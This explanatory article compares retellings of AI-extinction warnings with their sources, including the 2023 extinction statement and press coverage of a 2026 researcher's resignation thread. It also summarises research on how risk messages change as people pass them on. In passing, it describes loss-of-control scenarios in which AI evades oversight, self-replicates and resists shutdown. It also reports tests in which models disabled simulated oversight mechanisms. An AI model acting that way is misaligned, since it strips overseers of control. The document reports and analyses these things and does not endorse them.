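# How claims about AI extinction risk change in news and politics, and how to check them against the source

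## What AI-risk warnings say and how they reach the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of the best-known researchers in the field take the possibility seriously, and others think it is far-fetched. Most people know the dispute only from headlines, commentators, politicians and machine-generated summaries. They get secondhand claims, which are accounts of what somebody else said or found. A secondhand claim may have been retold several times since it left the primary source, which is the original statement, paper, survey, transcript or law.

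Claims can change on their way to the public. Amplification makes a risk sound greater than it did in the source, and attenuation makes it sound smaller. An attribution shift changes who holds the belief, as when a report presents one researcher's opinion as what "scientists" think. Plenty of reporting does none of these things. To tell whether a claim has changed, a reader needs some idea of what the people giving the warnings mean.

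### Loss of control, and why some researchers expect it

Many extinction scenarios involve "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining control, for instance by evading oversight or copying themselves to new hardware, and must have a propensity to use that capability. People must also deploy them with enough access to do harm. A system that can create its own cloud-computing resources has more opportunity to do so than a customer-service chatbot.

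Extinction is the most extreme outcome in this range, and some definitions of loss of control include much less severe ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. So a reporter who finds "loss of control" in a company document and writes "extinction" may be describing a different event from the one the company meant. Reports of experiments need the same care. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown concern component capabilities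 and do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from a machine, just as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A capable system will probably also try to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these help with almost any goal. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, might then lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. By the time people noticed that something was wrong and tried to switch the system off, it would be a better strategist than they are, and it would resist.

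That argument does not require malice. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers can instill values in AI only approximately, and that a small error might lead a superintelligence to divert "the resources we need to survive". Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate route to catastrophe that does not require superintelligence, in which people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

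Every step is open to doubt, as proponents admit. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceded "a lot of uncertainty and lack of clarity" about how such catastrophes could happen.

### Why others reject it

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the environment. They argued that none of these applies to current AI, and that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive because AI depends on mines, power plants and chip factories that people operate. They granted that a fully automated economy would remove that reason, but they expected full automation to take a long time and humans to be able to intervene at each major step.

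Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the dependence will last and whether anyone would notice if it ended. The checkpoints would be less useful if a system concealed what it was doing, as it does in the argument that AI could cause extinction.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat a small probability of disaster. Richards and colleagues likened worry about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely it is. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it, and that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His argument is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

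The label "skeptic" covers a range of views on AI extinction risk. Richards and colleagues called extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility", and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) allows that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but ranks other harms as more urgent. Reporting that such skeptics "say it can't happen" is as wrong as reporting that every worried researcher is certain of doom.

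### Seven statements behind "AI will kill us"

A headline writer can reduce at least seven kinds of statement to those four words: a possibility, a personal probability, a conditional, a forecast, a report of what others believe, a test result and a policy demand. One speaker may mix several. Krueger told the Canadian committee of his early concern that superintelligent AI "could cause human extinction", which is a possibility with no number attached. He then forecast that superintelligence is about five years away "if we don't do anything", which is a date for the technology rather than for extinction. "Many agree," he added, but nobody can check that report of other people's beliefs without knowing who they are. Surveys of experts are an attempt to supply the numbers. He ended by demanding immediate action to slow or pause AI development, which a person could support while thinking extinction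 improbable.

Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* includes Krueger's personal estimate that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, a condition that matters as much as the probability.

A bare if-then claim commits its speaker to less than any of these. Someone can believe that humans could never regain control from a misaligned superintelligence and that nobody will ever build one. A test result is narrower still, since it describes what a system did in a particular setup. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. "Simulated" and "at all costs" are qualifiers, which limit a claim. Other qualifiers include "could", "if", "more than" and "in a test".

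### One sentence from 2023

The most widely reported warning is a policy demand. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger says he initiated. The full statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the extinction statement. So did the chief executives of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the US congressman Ted Lieu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)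 notes that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that the center verified signatories by email or personal contact.

The signatories endorsed a ranking of priorities. The sentence they signed assumes that some risk of extinction exists, but it includes no probability, date, mechanism or particular remedy. The center deliberately kept it short. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

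That breadth makes a signature weak evidence of what the signer believes. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had signed it but did not think AI posed any risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the headlines surprised him. The headlines were understandable, since people who call for mitigating a risk usually think it exists, and Schneier conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

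### The reporting chain

The reporting chain is the sequence of retellings between a primary source and a reader. The full chain runs from the source to a press office or social post, a first news report, a headline, a rewrite, commentary, a political speech and finally the reader. Many claims skip a step or two. For example, the thread that carried Jacob Coxon's resignation warning was both the source and the social post.

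The Center for AI Safety changed the wording of the 2023 statement before any journalist did, heading its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement's word "alongside" puts two problems on the same list of priorities, while "on scale with" compares their size. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* opened with nearly the same phrase, "on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics", and attributed it to the open letter, where it does not appear. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made a similar change in its headline, though the line beneath restored the "global priority".

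The headlines also gave the same signatories different labels, each accurate for only some of them. They were "Top AI Scientists" in the press release, "Industry Leaders" in the New York Times and "experts" in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

Other outlets added what the center had left out of its statement. The first line of Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) added a time (AI "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us"), a mechanism (taking control over humans) and a remedy (limits). Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* put "extinction crisis" in quotation marks as something the group had proclaimed. That phrase does not appear in the statement, although the article quotes the real sentence just below. The BBC handled the missing mechanism better by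 taking several disaster scenarios from the center's website and telling readers where they came from.

Commentators also supplied details that the warning left out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "risk from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue agent, while Hendrycks was telling CBS News about malicious people designing bioweapons. They also guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet", and marked this as a guess with "We think".

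Politicians then responded. In remarks quoted by the BBC, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said people would worry about "reports that AI poses existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them. By this point, the 22-word statement had become "reports", and its call to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority had become a claim that AI poses existential risks.

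Some coverage weakened the warning instead. A reader commenting under Schneier's post transcribed a paragraph from the print edition of the British newspaper Metro that described the experts as "worried about the threat to jobs" rather than about machines deciding to kill us. If the transcription is right, this is severe attenuation, because the one-sentence statement the experts signed mentions extinction but not jobs.

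Rewrites of other sources have gone much further. In Daily AI Bites' *THE ALARM BELLS ARE DEAFENING*, more than 100 experts "confirm" that we are past the point of no return. The supposed source is the 2026 safety report, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". About thirty people wrote the report, with guidance from the hundred experts.

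### Six points of comparison

Six questions catch most of these changes. The examples below are invented.

| Point | The source | A retelling that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief it is | "Two of our forty engineers expect a catastrophe." | The company's engineers expect a catastrophe. |
| What event | "We could lose the ability to switch a system off." | AI could wipe us out. |
| How likely | "I'd put the chance at one in fifty." | She expects it to happen. |
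| By when | "It could happen this century." | It could happen within a few years. |
| On what conditions | "Without new safety rules, we will probably lose control." | We will probably lose control. |
| On what basis | "This is a hunch. Nobody has data." | Research shows it. |

All reporting shortens its source. The shortening is fair when someone who reads only the short version would answer the six questions as the source does, or would know that an answer is missing. The headline of TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* quotes the first twelve words of the 2023 statement and drops the comparison with pandemics and war. Readers lose some context but are not misled. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) includes the entire sentence and part of the preamble explaining its purpose.

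Leaving out a date usually does little harm because readers can see that it's missing, but if a report drops a condition or qualifier, readers assume there was none. The BBC kept the word "could". The Star-Advertiser's headline, *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*, has no such qualifier, so a danger the signatories wanted the world to mitigate sounds like one AI is already making worse.

Checking a report of a warning against its source doesn't show whether the warning is true. If a newspaper prints Krueger's five-year forecast word for word, with its condition, its report will still be accurate even if the forecast turns out to be wrong because governments do nothing and five years pass without superintelligence.

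## How the press retold Jacob Coxon's resignation warning

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its abilities, though critics disputed how long he was at Anthropic. Five days later, his opening post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The thread is short and public, so anyone can check a retelling against its wording.

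### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon opened by accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He predicted that their systems would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything". He then wrote the line that almost everyone quoted: "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers who spoke carefully to the press were afraid in private.

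Coxon also explained why people at the labs carry on. He said many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs, but doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race. He thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they should call for different conditions.

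The famous line, which contains a "could" and no probability, is one person's report of what other people believe. Coxon evidently shares the belief, since he gave up his job over it and wrote in his own voice that no other human activity is as dangerous. But as an insider, he was much better placed to know what his colleagues thought than whether they were right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that Coxon could describe thinking that was "common (presumably not universal)" at the labs, but complained that the media rarely separate such testimony from speculation.

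Evan Hubinger replied within hours. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, posted his own summary of the risks and noted that he was writing in a personal capacity.

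The three statements agree in spirit and differ on most of the six points of comparison.

| Point | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief it is | "The people building AI" | "We" for the possibility, "I personally" for the number | "AI developers" |
| What event | AI kills everyone | AI kills everyone | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" |
| How likely | "Could" | More than 10% | "Could" |
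| By when | The end of the decade | Within the next decade | The next few years |
| On what conditions | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| On what basis | What colleagues say, some of it privately | Personal judgment | An employee's overview |

Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate cover different periods. The decade has about four years left, while Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may think the danger comes early or late, but he didn't say, so nobody can apply his estimate to Coxon's deadline.

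The replies are good evidence that senior people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described, but weaker evidence for the rest of the thread. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was trying its best is in tension with Coxon's claim that neither company was acting responsibly. Marks wrote that he works there because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Neither man works at OpenAI or cited a survey of colleagues. Fortune (2026) accurately reported that two current employees had "confirmed some of" Coxon's assertions.

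Paddo went further and wrote that "the building confirmed it". For this, paddo partly relies on Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, citing it for the news that Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But paddo also counts a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the moment called for "extreme caution" as confirmation. A BBC report that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted lists Pachocki's statement among warnings made earlier in the month, before Coxon's. If the BBC has the order right, Pachocki was not responding to Coxon.

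### From "the people building AI" to "he believes"

The most common change was to present Coxon's testimony about other people as his own claim. Harding did this in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. ChinaTechNews.com wrote in *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) that Coxon "declared" that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. Max Foster told viewers of CNN's *What We Know with Max Foster* (2026) that Coxon "thinks" so.

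These retellings are probably right about Coxon's own opinion, but they omit his claim that the teams building AI share it, which was the news in his post. The omission weakens the warning, whereas one would expect a dramatic headline to strengthen it. One departing employee's alarm is easier to dismiss than alarm shared by the people still building the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) included the claim, attributed it to Coxon, and identified Hubinger as a current employee.

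TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) combined the attribution shift with a new condition. It reported that Coxon "posted that, without regulation, he believes" AI could kill us all by the decade's end. The word "regulation" doesn't appear in any of the seven posts. The condition has some basis, because Coxon wanted the race to stop and the whole thread arguably implies "if we carry on like this". He also discussed regulation on CNN that day, telling Anderson Cooper that AI companies were "begging to be regulated". But TMZ was wrong to attribute the condition to the post. It also chose the wrong condition, since the measures Coxon named in the thread were pacing agreements between labs and a temporary ban on capability improvements.

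Hubinger's estimate was also misattributed. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon, paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". Hubinger had written "we" about the possibility but "I personally" about the number, so the paraphrase attributed one person's estimate to an unspecified group of Anthropic staff. A few minutes later, in a conversation about Coxon, the host, Geoff Bennett, referred to what "he says" about a "roughly 10 percent chance". Coxon's thread contains no percentage. Ramkumar agreed with Bennett's broader point and did not correct the attribution.

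Briefly News' *Shut It Down* confuses Hubinger with Coxon, describing Hubinger as a former researcher who "worked at Anthropic". Hubinger's reply drew attention largely because he still worked there and led the relevant team, so the error removes much of the reason to notice it. The quoted phrase that opens the headline appears in neither Coxon's thread nor Hubinger's reply.

Some retellings attributed the belief to fewer people. A PBS News article reported that "some working on AI development" feared the technology could "threaten human life" before 2030. "Some" may well be closer to the truth than Coxon's phrase "the people building AI", since he wrote in his next post that many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. But a reporter who quietly corrects a source's overstatement has still changed what the source said, and readers can no longer judge the overstatement for themselves. "Threaten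 human life" is also weaker than "kill us all", because it can describe a danger to only a few people.

### More than 10% of what?

Many headlines combined a percentage with the word "could". Tom's Hardware ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and the BBC report used nearly the same words. NDTV asked *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade* and answered "Over 10% Chance".

The number in this wording could be either the chance of extinction or the chance that AI becomes capable of causing it. Similarly, an engineer who says there is a 10% chance that a dam could burst this winter may mean that the dam has a 10% chance of bursting. Or she may mean that there is a 10% chance that the dam is weak enough to burst, in which case the chance that it does is smaller, because a weak dam can survive a dry winter.

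Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance of extinction. He had just said flatly that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans, so it would be odd for him to then put the chance that it could at one in ten. Ramkumar read him this way too, as did Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which reported his view that the odds of human extinction within the next decade are over 10%. CNN correspondent Hadas Gold used the same construction, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks of a 25 percent chance that this "could all end terribly" and a 75 percent chance of a transformative technology. The two figures add up to 100, so the 25 percent has to be the chance of the bad ending itself, and the "could" is redundant.

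The most exact headline of the group has no "could" in it. McGreevy (2026) kept the speaker, the number and the ten years in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, written for Fox Business. Leaving out "could" doesn't amplify the claim, because the probability already expresses the uncertainty. Fox Business gave the same page a different title for browser tabs, in which a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the risk is above 10 percent. That title is less accurate because "admits" presents Hubinger's guess as a fact.

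The words "more than" are also easy to lose in retelling. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 40% can truthfully say that it is more than 10%, so Bennett's "roughly 10 percent" turns a minimum into a central estimate. According to CNN's transcript, Foster told viewers that another Anthropic scientist had put the chance at "something less than 10 percent". CNN labels this a rush transcript, so a transcriber may have misheard him, though Hubinger had typed the symbol ">", which is easy to read backwards on air. Gold gave the figure correctly in her first answer, and neither she nor Foster remarked on the difference.

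Foster also said that AI "could be capable of" wiping out humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon had written that AI could kill us, a claim about what might happen. Foster's wording again turns this into a claim about what AI is able to do, and "could be" adds a second hedge.

### Three deadlines become one

Axios wrote that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's timeframe and is a fair enough paraphrase of Marks's "next few years", but it cuts Hubinger's "the next decade" by more than half. Readers could catch the problem because Axios quoted all three men directly below. In its page summary, paddo wrote that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade", but it quoted him correctly in the body. The two phrases are so similar that writers confused them even with the original in front of them.

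The largest change to the date came in a translation. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese version of Ian Duncan's essay about the subculture around AI safety, puts Coxon's line in quotation marks but translates "by the end of the decade" as 本世纪末, "the end of this century", which is seventy years later. The next paragraph correctly reports that Coxon's colleague Hubinger gave odds above one in ten within ten years, and says that Hubinger was confirming what Coxon had written. A Chinese reader would reasonably conclude that Hubinger was far more alarmed than Coxon.

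Tom's Hardware dates Coxon's post to Wednesday, although he resigned on Tuesday, September 8. Both dates are right because of time zones. A copy of the post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on September 9. It was still Tuesday evening in California but already Wednesday farther east.

### Prophecy, threat and neglect

Other retellings kept the six points mostly intact but presented the warning as a prophecy. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called the thread a "loud prophecy of doom", and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* used a similar label. Coxon had said what people think could happen, without predicting that it would. In the interview Gizmodo was summarizing, he called the word "doom" "kind of silly", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

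The author and computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger's reply in full, but his headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented it as a threat. Newport plainly meant to shock, and he also had a serious argument about companies that build something they think might kill people. But a threat requires an intention to do harm, and a threat from Anthropic would have to come from someone speaking for the company, whereas Hubinger had written "I personally".

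Marcus's headline also overstates the warning, but in order to rebut it. He assures Anderson Cooper that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030", which answers a stronger forecast than any in the thread. Someone could agree with that headline and still believe that AI could kill us all by 2030, just as a homeowner can be confident that their house won't burn down this year and still buy insurance. Marcus is more exact in the text, where he describes Coxon as saying that the human species "might not be here in five years".

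Retellings of Coxon's warning differ on how he judged the companies' conduct. Osterhout summarizes his thread as saying that the people who lead the labs "are not doing anything about it". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* is much closer to the text. It tells readers that Coxon did not say the safety work was fake and that his complaint was about the pressure it operates under. But it says researchers at both labs see the hazards clearly, whereas Coxon said this of Anthropic's people and said that many at OpenAI fell short. The caption to a CBS video, *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, loses the same contrast by saying that both companies "are aware" that they are gambling with lives. It also replaces "responsibly" with "ethically", which shifts the criticism slightly from carelessness toward immorality.

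OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, was among the mildest retellings. It describes Coxon as fearing systems that "could threaten humanity" and omits the killing, the deadline and Hubinger's percentage. It keeps Hubinger's admission that the company lacks a clear solution, which many people would find more useful. Tom's Hardware handled that admission less well. Its opening sentence described how Hubinger "reassured the public" that Anthropic was trying its best, although the rest of Hubinger's sentence was about not having a plan.

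### What Coxon added in interviews

Reporters writing on September 10 had sources other than the thread, so some details missing from it have a legitimate source. For instance, The Next Web said Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. This isn't in the seven posts, but Ramkumar, who had spoken to him, said the same on PBS.

The most important clarification was that Coxon's warning was about future AI. According to TMZ, he told Anderson Cooper on CNN on September 9 that current AI is not a threat to civilization, but that the speed of its improvement frightens him. This was consistent with his thread, where he had written of what the systems "will soon be". The BBC reported that Hubinger likewise called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of endangering everyone.

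Several outlets kept the distinction between present and future danger. TMZ, despite its trouble with the quotation, opened by saying that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". CBS News' headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, also put the danger in the future, though Coxon told CBS that AI's development didn't look very different from *Terminator*. On PBS, Bennett explained that the worry was a chain of events involving a much more capable future system, not a chatbot out to kill people. Ramkumar then described that chain, from recursive self-improvement, perhaps within a couple of years, to systems that might reject human commands. He stressed that the researchers were not necessarily calling this likely. PBS gave the fullest explanation of any of these reports, but the same seven-minute segment attributed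 Hubinger's number to the wrong people.

Axios lost the distinction between present-day and future AI in the last line of its interview with Coxon. The line says insiders are warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it", but what they saw was present-day AI. Earlier in the piece, Axios had carefully reported a related distinction about Anthropic's behavior. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would do later. This is a milder charge than many readers would take from "neither company is acting responsibly", and Osterhout's gist, published six days afterward, omits it.

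By September 11, TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) was promising to reveal "just how much time we have left", which assumes there is a date. Coxon's thread says that people think the catastrophe could happen by the end of the decade, and they presumably also think it might never happen.

A week later, PBS News interviewed Coxon in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The description of the interview mentions neither the deadline nor the deaths. It lists him among those warning that rapid advances "threaten to outpace the ability to develop the tech safely". That is a reasonable way to introduce a television segment, but someone who first met the story there wouldn't know from the description that it had been about extinction.

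### "I agree with Jacob"

On September 13 Amodei told CNN, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei was saying that he disagrees with Coxon about something, but the quote alone doesn't show what. Paddo's title keeps the first four words of the quote, and the subtitle calls Amodei "the CEO Who Agreed With It".

The body of the post is better. Paddo argues that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. As paddo points out, Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, published the day before, ruled out a halt to training, while Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving capabilities. This is a fair comparison of two documents. But paddo also describes a man who "agrees it could kill everyone and keeps building". Amodei may well believe AI could kill everyone, given the 25 percent that Gold attributed to him, but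 the remark to CNN isn't evidence that he does. Paddo was stricter about a quotation in which Jensen Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish", and refused to rely on it after failing to find a primary source.

### Which points changed most

The table covers twelve retellings that altered at least one of the six points. A blank cell means the outlet kept the point or left it out. The table excludes opinion headlines and labels such as "Doomlord".

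| Retelling | Whose belief | What event | How likely | By when | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Coxon's | | | | | |
| ChinaTechNews.com | Coxon's | | | | | |
| TMZ, September 9 | Coxon's | | | | "Without regulation" | |
| CNN, host | Coxon's | AI is "capable" of it | "Less than 10 percent" | | | |
| PBS News Hour | "We", then Coxon's | | "Roughly 10 percent" | | | |
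| PBS News, article | "Some" developers' | "Threaten human life" | | | | |
| Briefly News | A former employee's | | | | | |
| Axios, opening line | | | | "This decade" for all three | | |
| paddo, page summary | | | | "This decade" for Hubinger | | |
| Huxiu | | | | End of the century | | |
| OECD | | "Threaten humanity" | | | | |
| McGreevy, browser title | | | | | | "Admits" |

Seven of the twelve reports changed whose belief it was. Three changed the predicted event, three changed the date, two changed the likelihood, one changed the conditions, and one changed the basis for the claim. Some changes made the claim stronger and others made it weaker. Several of these outlets printed the correct quotation within a few lines of the altered version. Tom's Hardware, Fortune, The Philadelphia Inquirer and the BBC report did not change any of the points they included.

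This section includes the twelve retellings because each changed something, so the counts can't be used as an error rate. Several of the judgments are also debatable, such as whether replacing "the people" with "some" should count as a change. Estimating how often the press got Coxon wrong would require a random sample of everything published about him, with coding rules set before reading it.

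## What is lost when a claim is retold

Researchers have measured how often claims change when people retell them and which parts people usually drop first, but mostly with subjects other than AI: an antibacterial chemical, nuclear power, food additives and health news. Some of their results apply to warnings about AI better than others.

### Amplification stations

Much of this research starts from the social amplification of risk framework, introduced in 1988 by Roger Kasperson and colleagues at Clark University and the research institute Decision Research. They wanted to explain why the public worries a lot about some hazards that experts consider minor and very little about others they consider serious.

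*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes news of a hazard as signals that travel through "amplification stations", including scientists, government agencies, news outlets, campaign groups and circles of friends. The people at each station receive more information than they can use. They filter it, interpret it, draw conclusions and attach values to it, and what they pass on may be stronger or weaker than what they received.

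The social amplification of risk framework also covers cases where public concern about a risk is weakened. Its examples of hazards that get less attention than experts think they deserve include radon gas, car accidents and smoking. Kasperson and colleagues also describe research on the American opioid crisis, in which a muted public response to growing warning signs before 2011 allowed the problem to become a national emergency.

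Critics say the framework can't be tested and is useful only in hindsight, and its creators call it a framework rather than a theory. One critic, Rayner, objected that it takes the experts' assessment as the correct baseline and treats everyone else's as a distortion. An essay from the James Hutton Institute credits the sociologist Arie Rip with a similar challenge, asking whether "amplification" describes a miscalculation or a value judgment. The objection is especially strong for AI extinction, because the experts disagree and there is no agreed level of worry to measure the public against. Comparing a retelling with its source avoids the problem, since the baseline is a text that anyone can read.

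### From one person to the next

A transmission chain is a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person passes a message to a second, who passes it to a third, and researchers record how the message changes.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, passed along 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six media articles with differing views for 18 minutes, then discussed triclosan with the second person without the articles. The second person talked to the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the transcripts and followed each one down the chains.

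In one chain presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen got through the next step and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, and the type of information made no significant difference. The topics also diverged between chains, with one ending up mostly about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding.

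Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the time the message reached the tenth person, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. Participants who considered the chemical dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who were less worried tended to drop the alarming ones, although this correlation was weak.

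The messages also changed the listeners' minds. The researchers modeled this with a simple equation in which everything runs from 0 to 1:

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (negativity of the message − old concern)

Someone whose opinion starts at 0.4 moves to 0.58 after hearing a message with a negativity of 0.8. That person then retells the message to suit their new opinion, which shifts the next listener's opinion too. In simulations of 50 such retellings, even a neutral message usually became strongly positive or strongly negative, depending mostly on the group's initial opinions.

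These participants worked from memory on a subject they knew nothing about. A journalist rewriting a resignation post has the post on screen, so the loss rates apply better to conversation than to journalism. The reteller's own opinion is more likely to affect journalism too, because a journalist with the full text still has to choose what to leave out.

### Dread, and a second look at the original

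Psychologists use "dread risk" for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Extinction by AI fits that description, so the most relevant of these experiments is in *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018). The 154 participants formed 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents with a balance of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person.

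At each step, more than a third of the statements were lost and over 40% were distorted, with no significant difference between the topics. But among statements that took a side, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains, compared with 65% in the food chains.

The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude in their discussion that negativity increases faster for dreaded topics, but their direct comparison of the two trends found no significant difference. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

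They also tested what happens when someone late in the chain sees the original documents. At the sixth position, each chain split in two. In one branch the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, and in the other they also read the four original documents. Those who saw the originals distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who hadn't seen the originals. Seven chains are too few to rule out a moderate effect on negativity.

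This suggests that a reporter who goes back to the source of an AI warning will probably get the speaker, the number and the date right, but may still choose the most frightening parts. The experiment is a limited guide here because it used a balanced source, and most warnings are one-sided. Coxon's thread was already almost entirely alarming, so retellings could hardly raise the share of bad news.

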